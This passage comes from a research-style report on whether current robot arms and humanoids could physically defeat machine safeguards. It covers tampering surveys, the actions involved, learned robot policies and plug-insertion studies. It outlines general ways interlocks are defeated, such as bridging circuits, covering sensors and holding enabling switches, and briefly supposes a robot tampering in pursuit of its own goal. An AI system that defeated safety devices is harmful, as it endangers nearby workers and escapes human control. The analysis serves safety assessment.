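# Whether current dexterous and humanoid robots can physically tamper with wiring and safety devices

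## Robots, safeguards and what counts as a demonstrated skill

Industrial machines can crush, cut and burn the people who work beside them, so designers add guards and protective devices, together called safeguards. Most safeguards are ordinary objects made of steel mesh, screws, switches, cable and glass, so a person with common tools can interfere with them. People do this often enough that ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the international standard for interlocks on machine guards, has a chapter on giving workers less reason to try. Engineers call it "defeat" when someone makes a safeguard ineffective and the machine then runs in a way its designer did not intend.

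Robots can now do some of the handwork involved in defeating a safeguard. *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026), from Physical Intelligence, a company that builds robot-control models, describes robots that drive a tiny screw, fasten a zip tie and push in a network plug using software that learned the movements. The question is whether robots of 2024–2026 could physically defeat a safeguard with the arms, hands and software they have. The candidates are arms bolted to a bench or floor, and humanoids, which have a human-like upper body and two arms, on legs or wheels.

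A robot that is physically able to tamper with wiring or safety devices may never have cause to. It might do so because a person ordered it to, because it misread an instruction or because its software pursued some goal of its own, but these are questions of motive. Physical ability is worth measuring separately, since a robot that cannot hold a small screw steady will not remove a cover whatever its motive. Tampering over a network requires no physical ability and is a matter for computer security. An intruder can change a controller's settings this way, and OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, notes in its technical manual that some robots' safety functions exist only as software settings, which an inspector has to check on a display.

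### The safeguards and the circuit behind them

The simplest safeguard is a fixed guard, a fence or metal cover that someone needs a tool to remove. A movable guard is a door or hinged cover that workers open during normal work. Because an open guard gives no protection, designers pair it with an interlocking device, a switch or sensor that lets the machine run only while the guard is closed. The actuator, which may be a cam, a shaped metal tongue, a magnet or a radio tag, is usually mounted on the door. A second part on the frame detects the actuator and signals the control system. Some actuators are coded so that a switch responds only to its matching actuator, and the number of possible codes ranges from a handful to more than a thousand. If a machine takes time to stop, a guard lock also holds the door shut until the danger has passed. *Machine Guarding*, a guide from the compliance publisher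 J. J. Keller, notes that closing the door should not by itself restart the machine.

Other safeguards detect people. A light curtain is an upright row of infrared beams, and a laser scanner sweeps a beam across an area. According to OSHAcademy's training material, breaking a beam of either stops the machine. Both protect people only if the machine can stop before a hand reaches the hazard. Designers may also turn these sensors off for part of a work cycle, which is called muting, so an inactive sensor has not always been defeated. Unlike the other safeguards, an emergency stop depends on a person noticing trouble. According to J. J. Keller, the US requires conveyors to have a stop switch or pull cord that every operator can reach.

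A robot cell in a factory usually has a fence, an interlocked gate and perhaps a scanner, and the robot goes to a safe state when a worker enters. If a worker has to be inside while the robot moves, for instance to program it, the robot runs at no more than 250 millimetres a second, and only while the worker holds a three-position switch in its middle position. The robot stops if the worker lets go of the switch or clenches it.

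Lundteigen, in a university course text on machinery safety, lists the parts of the safety circuit behind this hardware as an input element, a logic solver and a final element. On a typical machine, these are the door switch, a safety relay or safety controller that evaluates the switch's signal, and the heavy contacts that cut power to the motor. *Safety of machine controls to EN ISO 13849*, from the German accident insurers' institute IFA, states that the operator's safety on complex machines depends on the reliability of the control system.

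Engineers try to make these circuits fail-safe, so that a fault or a lost signal stops the machine. Tearing out a cable takes only strength, but on a fail-safe circuit it stops the machine. To defeat the safeguard, a robot would have to keep the machine running. It could do this by moving or covering a sensor, removing a part while leaving the rest working, or bridging the circuit, which means making an electrical connection that imitates the signal of a working safeguard. These tasks require controlled work at close tolerances, so the relevant robot results involve plugs, wires, screws and covers, and rarely lifting or force.

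### How a robot acquires a skill

Factories have traditionally programmed robots by position. A worker steers the arm to each point with a handheld control, and the robot stores the points and repeats the movement. This works very well as long as the parts and surroundings stay in place.

A learned policy replaces the stored points with control software, trained on demonstrations or by trial and error, that turns camera and sensor input into robot motion. The most common training method is imitation learning. A person controls the robot from a distance (teleoperation) and does the task tens or hundreds of times while a computer records the camera images and the commands. Training then adjusts a neural network until its output for each recorded image resembles what the person did. But if the robot drifts a few millimetres off course, its cameras deliver images unlike any in the recordings,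 and close agreement with the recorded commands no longer guarantees that the robot will move correctly.

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a large learned policy that takes images and a written instruction and outputs robot motion. Developers usually start with a network already trained on huge collections of pictures and text, then train it on robot data so that it can connect an instruction such as "pick up the screwdriver" to something in the camera image. The model outputs movements in chunks. According to the survey by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, Physical Intelligence's π0 model predicts 50 movements at a time and, at 50 movements a second, carries out 25 before it computes a new plan. New camera images therefore do not change the plan for half a second, though faster local control can still react to force. This delay hardly matters when a robot folds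 a towel, but in a contact-rich task, one whose success depends on forces between touching parts, it is long enough for a plug to catch on the rim of its socket and jam.

Fine-tuning is further training of a general model on one task or one robot, and it strongly affects what the model can do. *RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested VLAs on 30 table-top tasks. When a separate copy of π0.5, the successor to π0, was fine-tuned on all the demonstrations for each task (up to 1,000), it succeeded in about 43% of attempts. A version trained on a mix of about 50 demonstrations from each of many tasks succeeded in about 18%. A claim that π0.5 can do a task is therefore incomplete unless it includes how much demonstration data the model was fine-tuned on.

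Reinforcement learning, or RL, is training by trial and error against a measure of success. Developers can use it from scratch or as a kind of fine-tuning, as Physical Intelligence did. Its base VLA could pick up the screwdriver or the zip tie but struggled with the last millimetre of movement. The company left the VLA unchanged and attached two small networks to a compressed summary of its internal state. The actor edits the movement that the VLA proposes, and the critic estimates how well the edited movement will turn out. Both networks update hundreds of times a second on the robot. After 15 minutes of robot data, collected over two hours including resets, the median attempt with the network plug took 66 time steps, compared with 228 for the base model and 146 for human teleoperators.

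RL can raise reliability as well as speed. Gao and colleagues report on another method that combines a VLA with a small RL editor. Over four tasks with moving objects, it succeeded in 116 of 120 attempts, compared with 50 of 120 for fine-tuning on demonstrations alone. Online practice took ten minutes at most, but people still had to define success for each task and reset the scene after each attempt, which limits what the result implies for tampering. Someone who planned ahead could let a robot practise on a copy of the device, but a robot that came across the device for the first time would not have had that practice.

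### Five levels of evidence

At least five very different set-ups can produce the same clip of a robot seating a plug, and how much the clip shows about the robot's skill depends on which one was used.

1. A person teleoperates the robot. Success shows that the arm, hand and cameras are good enough for the job, and leaves the software untested.
2. The robot follows a script with known positions. Success shows precision and repeatability, given that somebody has already measured where everything is.
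3. A learned policy runs by itself on the station where it trained, with the same fixture, the same kind of object and the same cameras.
4. A learned policy works on unfamiliar equipment: objects, layouts or fittings that were not in its training or fine-tuning data.
5. The robot completes a long task unaided, from start to finish, and nobody resets a part, hands over a tool or corrects a grip along the way.

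Many high success rates drop sharply between the third level and the fourth. Gao and colleagues describe a simulated test in which a VLA with a single fixed camera fell from 95.3% to 16.8% success when the testers changed the camera's viewpoint. Yakefu and colleagues were more optimistic. They altered and partly blocked the images from a typical run and found that the models' output stayed steady. But they tested only one input, and changing the background is a milder disturbance than changing the camera angle, which alters where everything appears in the image. The degree of unfamiliarity also varies. Moving a known socket is a small change and switching to a socket of another make is a larger one, but there may be nobody outside the company who knows whether the pretraining data included something similar.

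The fifth level does not strictly build on the fourth. Physical Intelligence has reported a robot that made espresso for 13 hours, which is impressive endurance at one kind of work. Gao and colleagues caution, however, that running time does not show how often people intervened. To tamper with equipment in an unfamiliar plant, a robot would have to both handle equipment that was new to it and complete a long sequence of steps without help, with errors compounding from step to step.

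The first level, teleoperation, also matters here, because an interlock is still defeated if a person controls the robot through a headset. Teleoperation shows whether the robot's hardware can do the work, while the higher levels concern how much of the human operator's role software can take over.

### A hard case: the edited video

Suppose a company releases a ninety-second video in which a legged humanoid walks up to a cabinet, opens it, unplugs a cable and plugs in another. The video has four cuts and no caption identifying who or what controls the robot. Which level does this demonstration belong to?

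The footage demonstrates only the first level, and only within each shot. An operator out of frame could produce the same footage by controlling the robot, and so could a scripted motion with the cabinet placed on floor marks. The footage can't demonstrate the fifth level because someone may have straightened the plug or restarted the robot between shots. The number of takes is also missing. If a robot succeeds one time in ten, 22 takes give it about a 90% chance of at least one success, and viewers would see only the successful take.

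If the company adds the word "autonomous" and viewers believe it, the video moves up to the third level, and it stays there unless the company also discloses what the training data contained. Viewers still can't rule out help from outside the frame by watching the video. Organised tests have a similar problem. In RoboChallenge, entrants run their models on their own computers and send commands to the organisers' robots, and Yakefu and colleagues concede that an entrant could in theory put a human in the loop. They rely on honesty and urge entrants to release their models so that others can repeat the runs.

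The video shows that the hardware can make these movements. The robot may also have acted by itself, though the video doesn't prove it, and a security planner may sensibly prepare for more than the footage proves. An unbroken take with the operators in view would add some evidence, and a log of every attempt, with retries and human help marked, would add far more.

### How to read a success rate

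A success rate is the share of attempts that a robot completed, and it means little without the number of attempts. If a robot's true chance of success is p and its attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding n times in a row is p^n. Setting p^n = 0.05 gives p = 0.05^(1/n), the lowest true success rate that would still produce such a run with a 5% chance. This is the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound for a perfect score. It is about 90% for 30 successes in 30 attempts and about 97% for 100 in 100.

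| Attempts, all successful | One-sided 95% lower bound |
|---|---|
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 30 | 90% |
| 50 | 94% |
| 100 | 97% |
| 299 | 99% |

After n successes in n attempts, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n. One failure in 30 attempts lowers the bound on the success rate from 90% to about 85%. The bound also depends on the convention used. For 20 successes in 20, Gao and colleagues give 83.2%, the lower end of a two-sided interval, while the table's one-sided bound is 86%. For the ten-attempt tests common in robotics, *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) lists two-sided intervals calculated by Wilson's method, which is also standard: 72% to 100% for ten successes, 60% to 98% for nine, and 24% to 76% for five. The interval for five successes is too wide to show whether the robot is rather poor or rather good at the task.

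Comparisons between robots need even more attempts. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), a guide to testing policies, one policy succeeds in 15 of 18 attempts and another in 11 of 17, but the calculated probability that the second policy is better is still 11%. Telling a true success rate of 60% from one of 70% with the usual confidence takes about 356 attempts with each policy. Better statistical methods help a little. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024) criticises the textbook method, the Clopper–Pearson bound, as loose and favours tighter ones, but in an example from Gao and colleagues, 38 successes in 50 attempts still support a lower bound of only 64%. More attempts help more, and automation can make them practical. One automated cell runs about 850 attempts a day at drawer tasks.

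All these bounds assume independent attempts under the same conditions. *CORE-RL* (2026) meets this assumption by resetting a simulator to a fresh random state before each run. A physical robot that tries one socket thirty times in an afternoon, with one operator and one fixture, falls far short of meeting it. Its 90% bound applies to that socket on that afternoon, and no calculation can extend it to a different make of socket. Results also depend on who sets up the scene. Yakefu and colleagues saw measured rates change from 0% to 100%, or the reverse, with the same props, task and model. Testers who had built the model found the spots on the table where it worked and kept putting the object there. The organisers now have testers match each scene to a reference photograph, which makes results steadier but also keeps the range of scenes narrow.

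Testers also count success differently. Some allow retries, and 90% success with retries is a weaker result than 90% on the first attempt. Physical Intelligence plots successes per ten minutes, which mixes speed with reliability, so a faster robot can score higher without failing less often.

Low scores deserve the same scepticism as high ones. No successes in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to 26%, and at that rate a robot with four tries would succeed at least once about 70% of the time. A factory wants a robot to work nearly always, but a tamperer may need it to work only once. The robot may not get extra tries on a fail-safe circuit, where a fumbled attempt may well stop the machine and bring someone over to look.

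## The physical actions that defeating a safeguard requires

ISO's interlock standard defines defeat as an action that puts an interlocking device out of use or bypasses it, so that people use the machine in a way its designer did not intend or without the necessary protection. The standard's term "defeat in a reasonably foreseeable manner" covers actions that a designer could have expected and that people carry out by hand or with readily available objects. The notes to the definition list screwdrivers, wrenches, hexagon keys and pliers as readily available tools, and coins, adhesive tape, spare actuators and untracked spare keys as readily available objects.

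The word "foreseeable" limits what a designer has to plan for. Designers should expect a worker to use a screwdriver, but hardly to machine a special part. This limit is hard to apply to a robot, because its gripper may itself be a special part. The definition also covers only interlocking devices, which leaves out plain fences, light curtains and two-hand controls.

Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006) needed a broader definition for *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery*, their study of tampering in German plants. The full report, available from DGUV, the umbrella body of the German accident insurers, defines tampering as any act that makes a protective device ineffective, by any means, if people then use the machine without the necessary protection or in a way its designer did not intend. This definition suits robots better because a person beside the machine is in the same danger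 whichever tool the tamperer used.

Both definitions require the machine to keep running. Crushing a door switch on a fail-safe circuit stops the machine, so it is damage rather than defeat. Opening an interlocked gate mid-cycle is not defeat either, because it triggers the interlock. A technician can also work inside an open guard without defeating it if the designer supplied a mode for that purpose, such as slow movement under the three-position enabling switch described earlier. Using the escape and emergency releases that designers fit to locked guards is not defeat either.

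It is harder to decide whether bypassing a safeguard counts as defeat when the machine has no safe mode for a necessary job. Apfeld and colleagues found 82 machines on which people had defeated safeguards for special work such as set-up, programming or changing tools, and 63 of those machines provided no safe way to do it. These cases still count as defeat because the machines ran without their protection, even though the workers had a good reason.

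### How often people do it

The best-known figure is that about 37% of the protective devices on German metalworking machines are defeated, permanently or some of the time. It comes from a questionnaire that Apfeld and colleagues distributed in 2004 through training centres and inspectors. About 65% of the 940 people who returned it were inspectors or company safety specialists, and the rest were other course participants. The questionnaire, which DGUV reproduces in the report's appendix, asked what percentage of protective devices respondents thought were permanently defeated and what percentage temporarily. The average answers were 14.1% and 22.7%, or just under 37% in total.

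The 37% figure comes from respondents' estimates rather than a count of devices. The answers varied widely, with standard deviations of 14.5 and 20 percentage points, about as large as the averages. The survey had enough respondents to measure the average opinion to within about a percentage point, but that opinion may still be wrong. Company safety specialists, who probably know their own machines best, gave answers that add up to about 32%. *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) presents the results as experts' estimates, but later sources tend to omit that qualification. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012), for example, states that the study "has shown" the 37%.

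The same project also collected 202 actual cases. Inspectors filled in a longer questionnaire when they found a defeated safeguard or when staff pointed one out. They completed about 31% of the questionnaires on the spot and the rest afterwards. DGUV's *The defeating of protective devices on machines* (2015) calls the cases "actually observed acts of defeating", though inspectors will mostly have seen the result rather than the act. Since every case involved defeat, the sample can't show how common defeat is. It also favours tampering that an inspector can see over changes to software.

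These cases are much better evidence of what the work involves. In the 97 questionnaires that gave a time, defeating the safeguard took 11.6 minutes on average and up to three hours. One three-hour job would add almost two minutes to that average, so a typical case was probably quicker. In about three quarters of the cases, nobody had to make or buy a tool or key, and in ten cases the manufacturer had delivered the machine with the means to defeat its safeguards. Just over half of those who answered the question said that people had defeated the safeguard together with colleagues. Apfeld et al. found this surprising because most of the work was so easy. Their figures don't show whether the job needed a second pair of hands or the colleagues merely went along with it.

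IFA ran a new survey between 2020 and 2022 and published the results in DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*. It recruited 839 people through trade fairs, seminars, trade journals and social media advertising, so the respondents selected themselves. Just under 70% were occupational safety professionals. Respondents estimated that safeguards were temporarily defeated on 17.2% of the machines in their companies and permanently defeated on another 10%, or 27.2% in total. The average estimate was 39.6% for wood and metal companies, and it was higher for firms with fewer than 50 employees (37.1%) than for large ones (23.1%). EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), a French news item about the survey, also attributes some 10,000 injuries a year to tampering but gives no source for the number.

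The difference between 37% and 27% does not show that tampering has become rarer, because the older figure is a share of devices in one industry and the newer one is a share of machines in many industries. If workers defeat one of a machine's four safeguards, the machine counts as tampered with, but only a quarter of its devices do. The closest match to the older figure is the 39.6% for wood and metal, which is slightly higher, although 57% of respondents believed that tampering had declined over the previous ten years. Either survey's figure could be too high or too low, since safety staff may miss tampering that workers hide, and people who have seen a lot of tampering may be more willing to fill in a questionnaire about it.

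The rough size of these numbers is enough for assessing what robots can do. Ordinary workers defeat safeguards often and quickly, mostly with whatever is at hand, so the work can't require rare skill. But these workers know their machine and can feel when a screw has caught its thread, so a job that takes them ten minutes may still be very hard for a robot. If the respondents are right, roughly one in ten machines has a permanently defeated safeguard. On those machines, a person has already done the work, so the robot's dexterity makes no difference.

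### Four families of action

Tampering can be sorted into four families according to what the hand or gripper has to do.

- Making or breaking an electrical connection. This is work with plugs, wires and terminals, and it includes bridging. The parts are small and look alike, and they usually sit behind a cover.
- Removing or opening a guard. The work is mostly unscrewing and lifting. Opening a gate is easy in itself, but a tamperer also has to deal with its interlock.
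- Obstructing or displacing a sensor. The robot covers a sensor or moves it, or does the same to the part that it detects. Whether the machine then stops or keeps running depends on the kind of sensor.
- Holding a control in position. Some controls protect people by requiring a person's constant attention. An enabling switch is one example, and another is the two-hand control, which an operator has to press with both hands so that neither can be in the machine.

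The 202 cases involved 279 defeated safeguards. The appendix sorts them by type of safeguard, not by action, so they match the four families only loosely. Mechanical door switches made up 117 and guard locks another 31, and people could have defeated these in more than one way. Fixed guards such as covers and fences made up 101. Only 12 were two-hand controls or enabling switches, and only six were light barriers, light curtains or pressure mats.

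The newer survey has a similar ranking. About 45% of respondents said that people frequently or permanently defeat movable guards, compared with 32% for fixed guards and 15% for protective devices, which include light barriers and two-hand controls. DGUV says the last figure is low because protective devices get in the way less. People may therefore leave light curtains alone because they have little reason to defeat them, so the ranking doesn't show which safeguards would be hardest for a robot to defeat.

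The table shows what each family requires. The hand tools come from ISO's list. All other entries, including every number, are rough estimates for ordinary machine hardware. The surveys give only an average time for all the families together, which is 11.6 minutes.

| Demand | Electrical connection | Guard | Sensor | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sight | Pick out one small part among many similar ones, often in poor light | Find every fastener, including any in recesses | Find the sensor and judge which area or part it detects | Find a control that is meant to be visible |
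| Reach | 10–40 cm into a crowded cabinet | All the way round a panel, up to about 2 m | From near the floor to above head height | An open panel at waist to chest height |
| Force | Up to about 50 N for a plug, less for a wire | 0.5–10 N·m to turn a screw, then 2–20 kg to lift | Under 10 N to cover, more to shift a mounting | 5–20 N for as long as the machine runs |
| Precision | 1 mm or finer | About 1 mm at the screw head, 1 cm for the panel | From 1 mm to several centimetres | About 1 cm |
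| Hands | One for a plug, often two for a loose wire | One for screws, two for a large panel | Usually one | One or two, occupied throughout |
| Tools | None for many plugs, otherwise screwdriver or pliers | Screwdriver, wrench or hexagon key | None, or the same hand tools | None |
| Time for a person | 1–15 minutes | 2–30 minutes | Under a minute to 10 minutes | Seconds to begin, then continuous |

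Robots are usually strong enough for the work. Many industrial arms can lift a 20-kilogram panel, and 50 newtons is about the weight of a five-kilogram bag. Electrical work is hard because it requires precision where visibility is poor, and because a loose wire bends when the gripper pushes it. The robot also needs to know where to make a connection, since a perfect connection in the wrong place could achieve nothing or stop the machine. A teleoperator can supply this knowledge, but a robot working by itself would have to get it from a drawing, an instruction or its training.

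Turning one screw on a guard is easy, but a guard may have a dozen, and it comes loose when the last one is out. A one-armed robot must support the guard while turning that screw, or let the guard drop. Removing the guard may also be only the first step, since parts that require a different type of action are often behind it.

The accuracy needed to defeat a safeguard varies most among sensors. Covering a lens takes little accuracy, while moving a switch and its actuator without losing the signal may require accuracy to within a millimetre or two.

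Of the four actions, holding a control requires the least precision, but it must be kept up the longest, and the robot can do little else in the meantime. An enabling switch has to stay in its middle position, so the robot must press neither too lightly nor too hard. If a two-armed robot presses both buttons of a two-hand control, the control works as designed but no longer keeps people's hands out of the machine. Under the broader definition, this is defeat if someone else can then reach the hazard, even though the robot has altered nothing.

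### How designers raise the demands

KANBrief advises machine designers to reduce the incentive to defeat a safeguard, obstruct defeat, and make the control system detect it, and says that reducing the incentive matters most. This is sound advice for human workers, because a better view of the workpiece or a proper set-up mode removes a common reason for tampering. But neither makes a screw harder to turn. Management's commitment to preventing defeat, which 67% of respondents in the newer survey picked as a particularly useful measure, doesn't make tampering physically harder either. Reducing the incentive or securing management's commitment could stop a person from ordering a robot to tamper, but whether the robot can physically do it depends on obstruction and detection.

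Coded actuators are one way to obstruct tampering. ISO sorts interlocking devices into five types, partly by whether they are coded. Type 1 devices, such as hinge switches, work by contact and have no code. Type 2 devices also work by contact but have a coded actuator, such as a shaped tongue. Type 3 covers uncoded proximity switches, and Type 4 covers coded ones, such as switches that read a radio tag. Type 5 devices trap or release a key. Under the standard, coding is low-level with one to nine possible codes, medium-level with 10 to 1,000, and high-level with more than 1,000. If all codes were equally common, a randomly chosen actuator would match a switch with nine possible codes one time in nine, and a switch with high-level coding less than one time in a thousand.

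Coding therefore makes the right part harder to obtain but leaves the movements much the same. Dexterous hands don't help a robot that lacks the matching actuator. Coding also protects only the pair of parts that carry the code, so a coded switch on a gate doesn't make the fence beside it harder to unscrew. It is unclear how much time coding adds. The 202 cases averaged 11.6 minutes but included only two contactless switches, so that average is a poor guide to machines with electronic coding.

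Two-channel monitoring makes the electrical work harder. The safeguard sends its signal along two separate paths, and the safety controller compares them. If they disagree for longer than a short permitted time, the controller treats this as a fault and stops the machine or prevents it from starting. A robot therefore has to get both connections right. If it gets each one right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets both right 81% of the time. This figure ignores the time limit, which is a problem for a robot that works slowly and with one arm. On many machines, such a fault also blocks a restart until somebody corrects it.

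Special fasteners make guards and switches harder to remove. Some have heads that ordinary drivers don't fit, so they need a matching bit. Others, such as rivets and one-way screws, are meant to be permanent and have to be drilled or cut out, which takes more force and time than unscrewing and makes enough noise to attract attention. Designers can also mount a switch out of reach or in a narrow recess. This probably hinders a robot more than a person, because a robot's wrist and gripper are often bulkier than a hand and may block the camera's view of the part.

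A machine's controller can detect tampering long after the physical work is finished. KANBrief mentions plausibility tests, in which the controller checks whether the machine's signals are consistent with each other. For example, if a job requires workers to open a gate every few minutes and the gate's signal hasn't changed all morning, the controller can report a fault. A defeated safeguard would have to produce believable signals through the whole working cycle, and a connection that worked when the robot made it might be detected the next time the gate should have opened.

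## Plugging in and unplugging connectors

A plug is the easiest electrical part for a robot to handle, because it is rigid and usually fits its socket in only one way. Researchers have studied plugging in connectors closely, partly because car factories still rely on people to connect wire harnesses, the bundles of cable that run through a vehicle. *Behavioral Cloning for Robotic Connector Assembly* (Kernbach, Bargmann and colleagues, 2026) divides the job into inserting the plug, locking it and verifying electrical contact. It measures only insertion, which is also the focus of most other studies. A tamperer would need to complete all three steps, because a half-seated plug may carry no signal, and a machine with a fail-safe circuit would then stay stopped.

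### Why insertion is hard

The clearance between a plug and its socket is often a few tenths of a millimetre, which limits how far the plug can tilt. If the clearance is c and a length L of the plug is inside the socket, the plug can tilt by roughly c/L radians before it touches both walls. With 0.2 mm of clearance, that is almost 6 degrees when 2 mm of the plug is inside, but only about 1 degree at 10 mm. A plug that enters the socket at a slight tilt can therefore get stuck deeper in. Once the plug presses on opposite walls, pushing harder increases the friction that holds it there.

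Robots rarely know a socket's position accurately enough to avoid touching the rim. Kernbach and colleagues cite a camera system that locates VGA monitor connectors to within 0.6 mm and 0.4 degrees, but an error of 0.6 mm is larger than many clearances. The plug also hides the socket from a wrist camera, which shows mostly the gripper and the back of the plug as the tip reaches the opening. *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026) mentions this problem with a phone-style charger, whose prongs and socket the robot cannot always see. For the last few millimetres, the robot has to rely largely on the forces it senses, as a person does when plugging something in behind a desk.

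But force can also damage the connector. A stiff arm keeps pushing until it reaches the commanded position, so an error of one millimetre can bend a contact. Engineers therefore make the arm yield like a spring, and some add an explicit force limit. *SHaRe-RL* (Stranghöner, Hartmann and colleagues, 2025) lets the arm use up to 30 newtons in free space and lowers the limit as soon as the sensor measures contact. The limit is α(F) × 30 N, where F is the measured force and α is a factor that falls from 1 as F rises, chosen so that the force settles at 5 newtons. In 20 trials with a commanded push of 20 newtons against a rigid stop, the force settled within 1 newton of the 5-newton target in about 0.3 seconds on average. A 5-newton limit protects the connector while the robot searches for the opening, but it is too low to seat many plugs, so the robot has to detect when it can push harder.

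An insertion has five phases. During the approach, the arm carries the plug through free space to a point near the socket. It then searches for the opening by sliding the plug across the surface. Once the tip is in the mouth of the socket, the arm aligns the plug by correcting the remaining sideways and rotational error. It seats the plug by pushing firmly against the friction of the electrical contacts, often until a latch clicks. Finally, it checks that the plug is fully inserted.

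Conventional robots search in fixed patterns such as spirals, which engineers tune by hand for each connector. An earlier system from Kernbach's group stepped across the surface and wiggled the plug, succeeding in 76.7% of attempts. The phases also need opposite behaviour. Searching should be gentle, but Xu and colleagues note that hesitant contact makes an Ethernet plug catch on the housing around its port.

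### The RL-token method

Physical Intelligence's RL-token method, which pairs an unchanged VLA with a small actor and critic, is designed for these last millimetres. Xu and colleagues describe the following steps:

1. Operators teleoperate the task for one to ten hours, and the company fine-tunes its π0.6 model on the recordings.
2. The same recordings train an encoder and a decoder. The encoder compresses the VLA's internal state into a short list of numbers, the RL token, and the decoder has to rebuild the full state from it. The rebuilding works only if the token retains most of the information.
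3. The company freezes the VLA and the encoder. The VLA then attempts the task for a while, and a memory stores these attempts as the first practice data.
4. From then on, the VLA proposes one second of motion at a time, or 50 movements. The actor receives this proposal along with the RL token and the arm's own position readings. It outputs an edited version of the first 10 movements, which take a fifth of a second.
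5. The critic learns from past attempts, and the only reward comes from a person, who marks each attempt as a success or a failure.

The actor learns by minimising −Q(x, a) + β‖a − ã‖². Q is the critic's estimate of how well movement a will turn out in situation x, and ã is the VLA's proposal. The first term favours movements with a high Q, the second penalises departures from the proposal, and β sets the balance. Removing the second term hurt performance more than any other change Xu and colleagues tried, because the actor then had to explore every possible movement. They also blank out the proposal in half of the training examples so that the actor can't just copy it.

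Throughout training, a human operator decides when the VLA should hand over to the actor and can take control if the robot gets stuck. Xu and colleagues say the VLA can later learn to trigger the handover itself.

In the Ethernet task, training mainly made the robot faster. At 50 time steps a second, the median episode fell from 4.6 seconds to 1.3, compared with 2.9 seconds for teleoperation. The training used 15 minutes of robot data, not counting the demonstrations. Half of the trained robot's episodes were faster than every human demonstration. The base model tended to touch the port, back off, readjust and try again. The trained robot usually inserted the plug in one movement, and if it missed, it kept pressing and wiggled the plug, which none of the demonstrations had shown. Teleoperation is a slow way to plug in a cable, though, so the robot may still be slower than a person using their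 own hands.

Performance on the power cord task improved similarly (the paper calls the cord a charger), and the critical phase became about three times faster. Success rates changed little on either task, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the base model already being reliable. RL raised success mainly in the company's screwdriver and zip-tie tasks. Each task had 50 scored attempts, so even a perfect score would support a lower bound of only 94% on the true success rate.

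The company also scored both plug tasks only on the short insertion phase. Before each attempt, people reset the scene to a point just before the insertion, with slight variations. The scores therefore don't measure whether the robot could pick up the cable and bring it to the port. When the company scored the screwdriver and zip-tie tasks from start to finish, success rates were lower because errors from earlier stages carried over. The Ethernet and power-cord results are good evidence at the third level (a learned policy on the station where it trained), but only for the insertion phase.

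The comparison with rival methods is less informative than it looks. HIL-SERL, which combines RL with human demonstrations and corrections, failed to learn this Ethernet task. Yet in *VE2VF* (Kowalski, Li and Lee, 2026), the same method inserted an Ethernet plug in all 10 attempts at a socket it had trained on. Xu and colleagues attribute their result partly to sending the robot 50 commands a second instead of 10 and to not confining the arm to a small box while it explored. Such choices can evidently determine whether the same algorithm succeeds.

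### Five connectors learned from demonstrations

Kernbach and colleagues tested how well behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, could work without RL. The robot already held the plug, and 20 times a second a network took in greyscale webcam images and force readings and output the force the arm should apply next. The network received no position data, so it could not simply memorise where the socket was. The starting position varied by up to 20 mm and 10 degrees, about ten times the error that hand-tuned search methods usually handle.

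The main test used a 20-pin car-door connector. An operator recorded 300 demonstrations in 68 minutes, and the robot then succeeded in all 90 attempts, 30 with each of three separately trained copies of the network. The researchers also collected 300 demonstrations for each of four other connectors and tested each connector 90 times. The average success rate over the five types was 92.8%, and successful insertions took 0.66 seconds longer than a teleoperator's. If that average includes the perfect car-door score, the other four averaged about 91%.

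These figures do not measure complete connections. The robot's fingers would have hit the car door before the plug was fully in, so an attempt counted as a success at about 80% of full depth. The success threshold for the other connectors also came before electrical contact, and the test did not include latching. Kernbach and colleagues argue that the search is the hard part and that a simple controlled push can complete the connection. This is plausible for a straight connector with room around it, but the car door case shows that the robot may first need to change its grip.

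In most failures, the plug caught on the edge of the socket and the robot stayed there until time ran out. This happened often in early versions whose network received only the current image and force reading. The demonstrations include back-and-forth search movements, but without past readings the network couldn't predict which direction came next, so the opposing movements averaged out to none. Giving the network the last ten readings restored the search movement.

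The researchers also tried 25 image-processing networks on the same car-door data. Success rates ranged from zero to 93.3%, and low error on recorded demonstrations didn't reliably predict which networks would work. Developers therefore need a real socket to test on, and each new connector type needs its own demonstrations. Preparing a robot to insert a particular plug this way would require a matching plug and socket and an hour or two of work.

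### Tight clearances and a snap-in connector

SHaRe-RL comes closer to industrial electrical work. Stranghöner and colleagues used Harting modules, which are rectangular multi-pin connectors for machinery. The modules have 0.2–0.4 mm of clearance and snap into place at the end of insertion. The researchers split the job into short movements and scripted the predictable ones, including the approach, the coarse alignment and the actions after contact. RL controlled only the fine insertion, and within that only two sideways movements and one rotation.

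Training started from 20 teleoperated demonstrations and took three hours. An operator could correct the robot during training, but by the end it no longer needed corrections. It succeeded in all 20 attempts, averaging 3.5 seconds, while a skilled person controlling the robot with a hand-held device averaged 4.5 seconds. As calculated earlier, 20 successes in 20 attempts support a lower bound of 86% on the success rate, which is too low to show that the robot meets the near-zero failure rate the researchers say such factories require.

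Their comparisons indicate how much the result depended on human preparation. Without the scripted structure, a similar method succeeded 65% of the time. With the structure but no corrections during training, the success rate was 45%, and removing the initial demonstrations as well lowered it to 35%. Imitation learning with corrections reached 80% and then stopped improving, since it could do little better than its teachers. These figures come from only two training runs per method and 20 final attempts, so the smaller gaps may be due to chance.

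SHaRe-RL also includes one of the few automatic checks that an insertion is complete. A classifier trained on 20 successful and 20 unsuccessful demonstrations makes this decision from the camera image and the arm's position and force readings, which is weaker evidence that the plug is seated than an electrical test. SHaRe-RL reports that the policy's success remained robust on two other connectors from the same family without further training, though insertions took longer.

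### Sockets the robot has not practised on

Ma, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested transfer to unfamiliar connectors more broadly in *InsertAnything*. They trained their policy entirely in simulation, on the task of pushing a hexagonal peg into a hole with 0.1 mm of clearance. The policy uses no camera and instead receives the gripper's position relative to the socket, its speed, its previous movement and the force on its fingertips in three directions.

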